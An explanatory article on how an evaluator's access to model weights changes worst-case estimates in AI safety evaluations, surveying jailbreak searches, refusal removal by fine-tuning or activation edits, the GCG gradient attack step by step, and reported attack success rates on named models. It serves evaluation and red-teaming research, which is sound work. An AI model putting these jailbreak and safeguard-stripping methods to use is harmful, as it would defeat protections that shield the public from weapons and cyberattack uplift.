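# How Much Access to Model Weights Changes Worst-Case Risk Estimates in AI Safety Evaluations

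## What a worst-case estimate is and what model access adds

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tests how much harm the model could do or help someone do. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, evaluators mainly test how much the model could help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and some also bring in outside groups to run separate tests. The results influence whether a developer releases the model and with what safeguards.

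Evaluators try to estimate the worst case, meaning the most harm that a determined person could get out of the model. Averages are not much use for this, because a model that refuses 999 dangerous requests and answers the thousandth has still given out the answer, and someone who wants it badly will keep asking.

How close evaluators get to the worst case depends partly on their access to the model. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. Some evaluators can only send the model questions and read its replies. Others can use the weights, which lets them measure what happens inside the model and change it. Attackers' access varies too. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them. Tse, Galeev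 and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but cannot take back weights that are already public.

### Willing and able

A model may fail to help with something harmful because it refuses or because it does not know how. Evaluators distinguish willingness (or propensity) from ability (or capability). Neither term implies that the model has a mind. Willingness is how often the model answers a harmful request instead of refusing, and ability is how good its answers are when it does answer.

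A refusal rate is a poor guide to ability, and the two can even rank models in opposite orders. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of one coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to rewrite safe Python programs so that they contained SQL injection, a common flaw that lets an intruder send commands to a database. The largest version, with 14 billion weights, refused every time. The middle one refused 73% of the requests built on one collection of programs and 5% of those built on another. The smallest, with 3 billion weights, almost never refused, so judged by refusals it looks the most dangerous. After the researchers edited the weights to remove the refusals, the order reversed, with the largest model planting the flaw in 88–97% of cases and the smallest in only 25–48%. The study is preliminary and covers one model family and one fairly mild flaw.

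Commercial models show a similar split. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve of them on chemistry and biology, and separately scored their knowledge, their resistance to persistent questioning, and how usable their harmful answers were once they complied. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they did comply.

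If a model refuses a request and the evaluator cannot get past the refusal, the evaluator learns that the model is unwilling to help but not whether it is able to. This is one reason *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several countries, says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

### What there is to access

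A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. It turns the input's tokens into long lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers with its weights, which stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. The model then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the pick usually involves chance, a model can refuse the same question nine times and answer it on the tenth.

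A gradient lists how much a number computed by the model would rise or fall if each of the quantities behind it changed slightly. The number might be the probability that the model's reply begins by agreeing to help. Developers train a model by computing how each weight affects its error, adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeating this many times. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and other people can fine-tune them to stop refusing. One can also keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which suggests what tokens to swap to make agreement more likely. Computing either kind of gradient requires using the weights.

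The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out which techniques each level allows.

| Access | What the evaluator has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Fixed test questions, hand-written attacks, automated trial and error, strings found by attacking other models |
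| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal signals, such as token probabilities | Searches that those probabilities guide |
| White-box | Use of the weights, activations and gradients | Gradient searches, changes to activations, fine-tuning, study of the model's inner workings |

There is no sharp line between grey-box and white-box access. Casper and colleagues count limited access to activations as grey-box. They also describe arrangements in which an auditor can run any computation on the developer's machines but can't copy the weights. For most tests, this is as good as having the weights.

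Even the small step from black-box to grey-box access helps. With token probabilities, an evaluator can work out from a single pass through the model that a particular harmful reply has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing. Without them, the evaluator would have to ask the question many thousands of times to estimate that chance well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect deeper access to reduce false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that the evaluation misses. They add that the level of access does not determine which version of the model an evaluator gets. A developer can offer black-box access to a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer without refusing, which lets the evaluator learn a good deal about the model's abilities without access to its weights.

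### The worst case and the estimate

Let A be the set of all attacks open to a particular attacker, and let h(a) be the harm that attack a produces. The worst case for that attacker is

W(A) = the maximum of h(a) over every attack a in A.

An attack here consists of the text the attacker sends, how many times they send it, and any change they make to the model. The measure h can be the probability of a harmful answer, a grade for how useful the answer is, or the share of questions the model gets right on a test of dangerous knowledge.

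No evaluator can try everything in A. They try some smaller set T, and report

estimate = the maximum of h(a) over every attack a in T.

Every attack in T is also in A, so the estimate can never exceed W(A). It equals W(A) only if the evaluator tried an attack as good as the best one in A. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) similarly points out that the worst behaviour found by varying only the input is a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour. The shortfall could be large because the space of inputs is enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different strings of just 20 tokens.

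Sampling more replies can change the estimate substantially, even without clever prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave one reply to each and always chose the most likely token. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 replies per request from the same model, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

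Published results usually come as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person but is often another AI model. For a worst-case figure, an evaluator counts a request as broken if any of the attacks tried on it worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that this figure depends heavily on the number of tries. A request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries, so the same weakness can be reported as 1% or 98%.

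Judges are also the exception to the rule that an estimate can only fall short. Suppose the true success rate is α. The judge flags a share TPR of the answers that really are harmful (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones (the false positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the evaluator should expect to see:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

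Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, the measured rate will be about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. If 80% are harmful, the measured rate will be 73%. For a model that seldom fails, most of the apparent failures may therefore be the judge's mistakes. Taking a maximum makes this worse, since the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be one inflated by an error.

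These errors are common. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the AI judge rated the harm in answers 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale than three human experts did. The researchers use the judge only to rank models. Some supposedly harmful requests are also harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one well-known collection included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

Confusing a model's willingness to answer with its ability to answer well also inflates scores. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested 37 jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request to get past refusals. Most scored well below the figures in the papers that introduced them, partly because earlier judges had given high marks to answers that complied but were useless. Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, so *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives one score for getting past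 the refusal and another for how much of its original accuracy the model keeps.

A worst-case estimate is a trustworthy lower bound only after someone competent has read the answers it is based on. This check takes less work than most because a maximum depends on few answers.

### A better search or a larger set

An evaluator with the weights can compute gradients with respect to the input and use them to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply. The string often looks like gibberish, but any user could paste it into a chat window. It was therefore already in A, and finding it does not change the worst case, W(A). The gradients improve the search, which raises the estimate towards W(A).

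Someone using a chat service cannot change the model. They cannot cancel the activations associated with refusal while the model runs, or retrain it on examples of compliance, so A does not include those attacks for them. We can write each attack as a pair of a change to the model and an input. The change is always "none" for the chat user, but can be anything for someone who holds the weights. The weight holder's set of attacks contains all of the chat user's, so its worst case is at least as high, and experiments often find it to be much higher.

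Mixing up the two uses of the weights leads evaluators to overestimate or underestimate risk. If an evaluator fine-tunes a closed model and presents the result as the danger from ordinary users, the estimate includes attacks that those users cannot carry out. Only sending queries to a model whose weights are about to be released leaves out most of what people could do with it once they have the weights. This second mistake has precedent. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of its testing before the release of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight families, mention no attacks that changed the model.

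Evaluators sometimes overestimate the worst case on purpose. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times the load it will carry, and propose tampering as a stress test even for models that outsiders can reach only through inputs. This is reasonable as long as the report states which attacks the estimate is based on.

The set A of a chat user's attacks should include strings found with gradients, even if nobody could find them without the weights, because someone with better tools can find a string and post it for everyone to use. An attacker can also compute strings on an open model and try them on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, this produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, closed models of 2023. One could reasonably object that such strings aren't open to an ordinary chat user, and define A more narrowly by the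 attacker's skill and budget. Jin and colleagues do something like this when they assume an adversary with general scientific literacy, no specialist training and no laboratory. But leaving the strings out of A relies on an assumption about attackers, namely that none of them will find the strings.

### Four attackers

For a user of a service, A contains whatever the service will accept: single questions, long conversations, uploaded documents, the same request repeated a thousand times, and any settings the provider exposes. Everything passes through the provider's filters, which can matter as much as the model. Jin and colleagues distinguished replies the service silently dropped from refusals the model wrote, and found drop rates of up to 78.6%. The provider can also watch for abuse, close accounts and patch weaknesses, so this A can shrink after release.

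Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model on their own examples. These customers have all the inputs of an ordinary user, plus every training set that the provider will accept. They cannot see the weights or edit activations directly, and the provider can screen the examples and test the resulting model. Fine-tuning access still meaningfully enlarges A. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model using only its fine-tuning service.

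Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can change it in any way and send it any input, without filters or monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, notes that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining a model on harmful examples. Money and skill limit this attacker. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they also say that one group can do the work and pass the altered model on to many others, which weakens that limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly lists deliberate retraining for harm among the tests to run before a release.

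Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can do almost everything that a holder of open weights can do, though running the model without the developer's software may be harder. Che and colleagues count leaked models among the reasons to test tampering, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include model theft in one of the four risk categories they want auditors to cover. A closed model therefore has at least two worst cases, one for its users and one for a thief. The thief's worst case doesn't include the likelihood of theft, so anyone judging the overall risk has to weigh it by the developer's security. Only the developer, or someone to whom the developer gives white-box access, can estimate the thief's worst case before a theft happens.

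### A thousand prompts without a failure

Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 harmful prompts at random from a large collection, sends each one once, and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers on such prompts is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless. The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it misses a fifth of them, the bound rises to about 0.37%.

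Even taken at face value, 0.3% is not very small for a popular model. A million such prompts could yield 3,000 harmful answers.

The larger problem is that the bound applies to a rate, while the worst case is a maximum. If one prompt in a billion in that collection gets a complete and dangerous answer every time, and the rest get none, the rate is far below 0.3%, but the worst case is as bad as it can be. The chance that 1,000 random draws include that prompt is about one in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses part of this problem. It defines worst-query risk as the highest probability of a harmful answer among n queries, and uses a small test to forecast how that risk grows with n. The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the misuse experiments assume attackers who do not adapt.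 Real attackers read the refusal, reword the request and try again, and the 0.3% bound does not cover the prompts they end up with.

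## Searching for harmful answers with queries alone

An attacker who rewords a refused request and tries again is running a search. Evaluators with black-box access do the same more systematically, usually with software. Their methods differ in the information they extract from each reply and the resources they require.

### Kinds of query-only search

Repeated sampling is the simplest query-only attack. The evaluator sends the same request many times, often with random changes to spelling or capital letters, until a harmful answer comes back. The only feedback is a judge's verdict on whether to stop, and nearly all the cost is queries to the target, the model under attack. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven query-only attacks on four open-weight models and GPT-4o, with at most 100 calls to the target for each of 200 harmful requests. Sampling with random changes got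 harmful answers to 81.3% of the requests on average. Seven of the other attacks used a second language model to write prompts, and six of them did worse.

An attacker model that rewrites requests typically reads the target's refusal and writes a new version, often guided by a judge model's score. Some versions use tree search, which pursues several lines of attack and drops the weak ones. This moves much of the computation from the target to the attacker model, which can run on the attacker's own hardware. The most effective attack in the *Fair ASR* comparison was a rewriting attack that succeeded on 98.7% of requests with an average of 3.9 calls to the target. It needed few calls because it checked each rewrite, and often redid it, before sending it.

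Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts, alters or recombines them, and builds the next batch from those that score best. It uses many queries because it must score every candidate and most alterations don't help. Two attacks of this type averaged success rates of only 27.7% and 43.7% in the same comparison. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) achieved much more with few queries by identifying which parts of a prompt trigger refusals and altering only those. Their attack succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o with 25 queries each. However, they identified those parts by examining the internals of an open-weight model, so the method requires access to some model's weights, though not necessarily the target's.

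An evaluator can also train the attacker model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attacks and adjusts the model's weights to make similar attacks more likely. Most of the computation happens before the first real test. OpenAI's attacker, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*, took about as much computing power to train as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It was trained mostly on prompt injection, which is hiding instructions in web pages, emails or files that the target reads. During an attack, it receives the target's replies and judges' verdicts. It often receives token probabilities too, and in those cases its access is grey-box. On scenarios from a 2025 contest, it found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had.

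People can use anything they notice in a reply and whatever they know about other models, and they can invent kinds of attack that no program was set up to try. But they are slow and expensive. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, people spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters around its models, for one fully successful attack. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's own testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also compared human attackers with automated attacks.

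Expertise helps in finding jailbreaks even when software sends the prompts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks by combining techniques from a set of 67 known ones, either at random or with an expert choosing the combination. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of 500 expert ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. The expert combinations mostly had more success in the same areas where random ones already did well.

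### How token probabilities guide a search

Token probabilities make it possible to measure how likely a rare reply is from a single query. A search can therefore detect improvements too small to notice in the replies themselves, such as a rise in the chance of compliance from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. After each small change to the prompt, the search checks the probability that the reply will open with a word of agreement, and keeps the change only if that probability went up. Many of these small gains can add up to a working attack.

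A weakness of this method is that a reply can open with "Sure" and still contain nothing useful. Many providers also withhold the probabilities, so an evaluator who gets only text may seem to have lost most of the ability to search.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, used the target model's own comparisons as a substitute. They showed it two versions of a prompt and asked which was more likely to get a compliant reply. Asking for a score from 1 to 100 did not work. On an image task, the model gave nearly every version a 0, a 5 or a 95, which hides small improvements. Comparisons were much more informative. The model often missed a real improvement, but that only slows the search. When it wrongly preferred the new version, the two were usually close.

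For the jailbreak test, the researchers took 50 harmful requests and attached a string of tokens to each. At every step, they replaced a random stretch of the string, prompted the target model to compare the old and new versions, and kept the preferred one. The search was limited to 200 queries.

| Target model | Success before the search | Guided by token probabilities | Guided by comparisons | Mean queries with comparisons |
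|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

On GPT-4.1 mini, the search with more information did worse, scoring 56% against 98% for the search that used only comparisons. Zhang, Ding and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an agreeable opening triggered the model's defences, while a request to compare two prompts looked harmless. Whatever the cause, someone who has the probabilities can still ask for comparisons, so the worst case for that person is at least 98%, and the lower score reflects a poorer search.

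These success rates depend a good deal on templates that earlier researchers wrote by hand for each model, which the searches used as starting points. From a random start, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78% and the average number of queries rose from 12.5 to 27.9, although success on Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100%. Two small AI models judged the answers, so some answers counted as successes may be compliant but useless. The method can also fail completely. In jailbreak tests, GPT-4o mini refused to make the comparisons that guide the search.

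Comparisons don't always work as well as probabilities, either. In another experiment, Zhang, Ding and colleagues altered pictures slightly to make models misidentify them, using 1,000 queries per picture. Against GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded 87.7% of the time with probabilities and 50.8% with comparisons. Against a small Qwen model, the rates were 96.5% and 21.0%. Probabilities gave a lower success rate on only one of the six models tested both ways. Token probabilities are therefore often valuable to a search, but an evaluator without them may still get a high estimate. A provider shouldn't rely on hiding them for protection.

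### What the budget does to the result

If one attempt works with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, an evaluator has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one in 1,000 tries and about a 95% chance in 3,000. An evaluator who stops at ten tries has about a 1% chance.

Putting a model's average failure rate into this formula can give a badly wrong estimate when some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose the average is one in 1,000. If every request has those odds, 1,000 tries at each will succeed on about 63% of them. If one request in 100 succeeds a tenth of the time and the rest never do, the average is the same, but 1,000 tries at each will succeed on only 1% of the requests.

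Measuring each request separately brings the opposite problem. A request that works once in 1,000 tries has a 90% chance of showing no successes in 100, and the formula will then treat it as safe forever. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, get around this by estimating how the odds are spread over all the requests. On their model, the share of requests that have still not broken shrinks roughly as

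unbroken after N tries ≈ unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α,

where α depends on how many requests have odds close to zero. The more there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the remaining requests give way. If 30% are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 12% will be unbroken after 1,000.

They tested their method on 159 requests. When they attacked GPT-4.1 mini with randomly altered text, the true success rate at 1,000 tries was 92.6%. Measuring each request separately over 100 tries predicted 77.2%, while their method predicted 89.4% from the same data. Across all their tests, their method reduced the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7. Success rates at large budgets can therefore be estimated from far fewer tries, but each fit holds only for the attack, model, judge and set of requests used to produce it.

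The query budget can also change which attack looks strongest. Against Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that tree search succeeded more often than repeated sampling with five calls to the target (60.5% vs. 43.5%), but less often with 100 calls (91.5% vs. 96.0%). A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its budget, and reporting success rates at several budgets is better than reporting a single figure.

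All of this assumes that the tries are independent, but sometimes they are identical. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that one of their own experiments had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to always pick the most likely token, which in effect repeated a single attempt. They suggest checking for this by dividing the number of distinct replies by the number of tries. After they turned on random sampling, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

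Independence also fails when the attacker learns from earlier replies, and the formula can then understate the danger. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as separate attempts or in a sequence where it could read earlier replies. The attacker succeeded in more cases with the sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. A provider can instead lower the attacker's chances by closing the account or fixing the weakness partway through.

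Averages over single attempts hide many of the harmful answers that repeated attempts can find. In one test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, a defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, yet 12 of 100 harmful requests got through at least once in 100 attempts. A second defence stopped only 95.6% of attempts but let fewer requests through, 10 of 100. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a stricter count, in which a request is broken only if every attempt succeeds. That count is useful for judging an attack's reliability, but not for estimating worst-case risk.

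### Results on 2026 models

For more recent models, He and colleagues allowed up to 20 calls to the target model for each of 100 harmful requests. They also built an attack that combines elements of the other attacks.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling with random changes | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| Eight fixed templates | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Tree search | 50% | 12% | 43% |
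| Rewriting with a check before sending | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| Combined attack | 85% | 80% | 46% |

Access is the same in every row. An evaluator who tried only repeated sampling on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have reported a 2% success rate, while one who tried the combined attack would have reported 80%. Even the best row understates the worst case, since leaving one component out of the combined attack raised its success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 46% to 57%. An AI judge decided what counted as harmful, so the exact rates are less certain than the size of the gaps between them.

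Rates were much lower in a larger test of Anthropic's models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five AI judges from different companies agreed. Tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% to the newer Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, without feedback, succeeded on 3.0%, 0.4% and 7.6%, respectively. Fixed disguises such as codes and role-play scripts almost never worked on the two models tested with them.

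About half of the tree search's apparent successes against each Fable model came at its first step. Franco takes this as a sign that longer searches gain little, but the search stopped after three steps, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who continues for hundreds. The success rate against Fable 5 was also low partly because the model returned nothing to 44% of the attempts in the main comparison. When it did reply, tree search worked 9.7% of the time, close to the 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 is harder to compare because Franco used a newer attacker model against it.

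Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with either random or expert combinations. This doesn't contradict Franco's results, since a model can fail on many separate requests without any one jailbreak covering 75% of an area. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random draws still allows up to about 0.3% of the combinations to be universal. There are more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 universal ones could remain. The test also didn't include any attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

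OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4% on one set of prompt injection scenarios. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, so an attacker with a different style might do better.

### Limits that bind attackers more than evaluators

Chen and colleagues write that providers cap the rate and total number of an ordinary user's requests, charge for them, and may slow down or suspend the account after repeated failed jailbreaks. A developer can lift the caps, exempt an evaluator's accounts from bans, and turn off the filters around the model without giving access to the weights.

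In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) ran one automated search that took 660,000 queries and cost $330, and another that took 800,000 queries and cost $210. They used accounts that were exempt from bans. On a normal account, so many flagged messages would probably have led to a ban before the search finished. AISI therefore recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many messages as well as checking each one.

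An evaluator with these exemptions may therefore overestimate what one ordinary user could find. Wallace and colleagues make this point about the GPT-Red test, which left out the protections OpenAI places around its models. But evaluators also face limits. Franco abandoned one type of attack on Fable 5.1 after running out of credits, and a well-funded attacker might have continued.

Caps and bans also make it harder to find a jailbreak than to use one that has already been found. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Once someone has posted the jailbreak, the next person may need only one query.

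## Searching with gradients and comparing the results fairly

An evaluator who can only query the target model has to try a change to find out whether it helps, while one who has the weights can also compute in advance which changes look promising. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which many later attacks build on. GCG looks for a string of tokens that, when added to the end of a harmful request, gets the model to answer the request.

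### How GCG works

The search needs a number that falls as the attack gets closer to working. Zou and colleagues choose a target reply that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is" followed by whatever the user asked for. The number, called the loss, is

loss = −log P(target reply | request + added string).

The loss is about 13.8 if the model gives the target reply a probability of one in a million, and 2.3 if the probability is one in ten. The target covers only the opening of the reply because a model that has started to comply usually continues. The target also repeats the request because a string that changed the subject, for example by asking for a joke, would make "Sure" alone more likely too.

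The string is usually 20 tokens long. Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the string. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token replaced the current one.
2. For each position, shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated drops in loss, often 256 of them.
3. Draw 512 candidate strings at random from the shortlists, each with one token swapped.
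4. Run the model on every candidate to get its actual loss, and keep the best one.

The search then starts again from the new string, usually for 500 steps.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 2 million ways to change one token in a 20-token string. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and the search tests a tenth of them. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) notes that the gradient is used only to build the shortlist, and the exact test determines which candidate is chosen. An evaluator who could look up the probability of any chosen reply could run the exact test without the weights, but would have to draw candidates blindly from the 2 million.

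GCG's usual settings require 500 × 512 = 256,000 model evaluations to find one 20-token string. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of how much computation these attacks need. By a common approximation, computing a gradient takes about as much computation as three evaluations, so the 500 gradients add less than 1%. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) calculates that one GCG step uses as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens each. A full run therefore uses as much as sampling 46,000 such answers to the same request.

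A low loss does not guarantee a harmful answer. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B, the model refused less often, but the answers that did comply were no more likely to be seriously harmful. They saw much the same with a version of GCG that rewards harmful answers instead of agreeable openings, and they don't know why. The standard target also suits many newer models badly, because the search pushes them to open with "Sure, here's", which they rarely do even when complying.

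### Why tokens are harder than pixels

Gradient attacks became well known through image recognition, where, as Nasr and colleagues recall, simple gradient methods broke defences far more effectively than any person could. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, and a gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes very well. Each halving of the change cuts the prediction error to roughly a quarter. An attack can therefore adjust every pixel slightly at once, recompute the gradient and repeat.

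Tokens are discrete, so a gradient computed at one token may give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of replacing it with another. GCG therefore tests hundreds of candidate replacements instead of taking the one the gradient ranks highest. Small changes in wording can also shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways.

One way around this is to let the search use mixtures of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, which can change gradually. A prompt can only contain real tokens, so the search has to end by choosing one for each position, which often makes the attack much weaker. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) reduces this drop in strength by pushing the mixtures towards single tokens during the search. Its method ran 33 times faster than GCG and succeeded more often.

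Even a string of real tokens may be useless to someone typing into a chat window, because the software that splits the typed text may produce different tokens from the ones the search found. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, checks for strings that work as tokens but that no text input can reproduce. Such strings should not count towards the worst case for a chat user.

### The same attack on the same model

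Published success rates for GCG vary widely, even on the same model and the same set of harmful requests. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five for Llama-2-7B: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%.

Randomness in the search probably explains only a little of the spread, although they think it is the likely cause. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated their attacks on other models ten times with different random seeds, and the standard deviations were only about 2 to 5 percentage points. Luck in the choice of requests is not enough to explain the spread either. If two groups each drew 100 requests from the same collection and did everything else identically, their results would seldom differ by more than 14 points.

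Most of the gap more likely comes from how each group ran and scored the attack. Tan and colleagues show that scoring alone can change the result. GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was 93.3% when they counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, but 62.6% when they used GPT-4o as the judge.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also ran their own version of GCG. On Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it did about as well as sending the requests with no attack. They suggest that their version may have stopped too early and that developers now train models to resist well-known attacks. The second explanation can't fully account for the result, because Beyer and colleagues ran 250 steps of GCG on Llama-3.1-8B and got harmful answers to 37% of requests when they sampled one answer per request, and to 79% when they sampled 50. The two studies used different requests and judges,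 but an evaluator who had seen only the first result might have concluded that gradients were no use against this model.

### What the results say about model size

Tan and colleagues ran GCG on three open-weight models and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Weights | Success on general harmful requests | Success on harmful coding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 62.6% | 66.1% |
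| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 4.0% | 12.3% |

They conclude that larger models resist GCG better, and suggest that the loss of a larger model is harder to search, but three models can't establish this. The models come from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, which trained them on different data and taught them to refuse in different ways. The largest also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a target reply that opens with agreement may suit it poorly. With only one model at each size, the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of these other differences. GCG also did about equally well against the two smaller models on coding requests.

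The study does show that a small GCG run finds little on gpt-oss-20b. Tan and colleagues used 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations. This is under 8% of the usual number, so a longer search might find more.

A better test would use one family of models with the same safety training, and give the search more computation on the larger ones. Evaluating a model with ten times as many weights takes about ten times as much computation, so the same amount of computation allows only about a tenth as many steps. Cakar and colleagues also found that larger models resisted their attacks, but they say their computing power was limited.

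*Claudini* (2026), a study of attack algorithms written by AI agents, comes closer to such a test. Its targets included the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection. The researchers allowed ten times as much computation for the larger model. The two best attacks succeeded in 92% and 84% of cases on the smaller model and in 100% on the larger. Size gave no protection here, though the attacks only had to make the model print one particular word.

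### Twelve defences against four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) is the broadest comparison of gradient attacks with the alternatives, although gradients play a small part in it. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues suspected that the developers had tested against fixed lists of old attacks, or against automated attacks not adapted to the defence.

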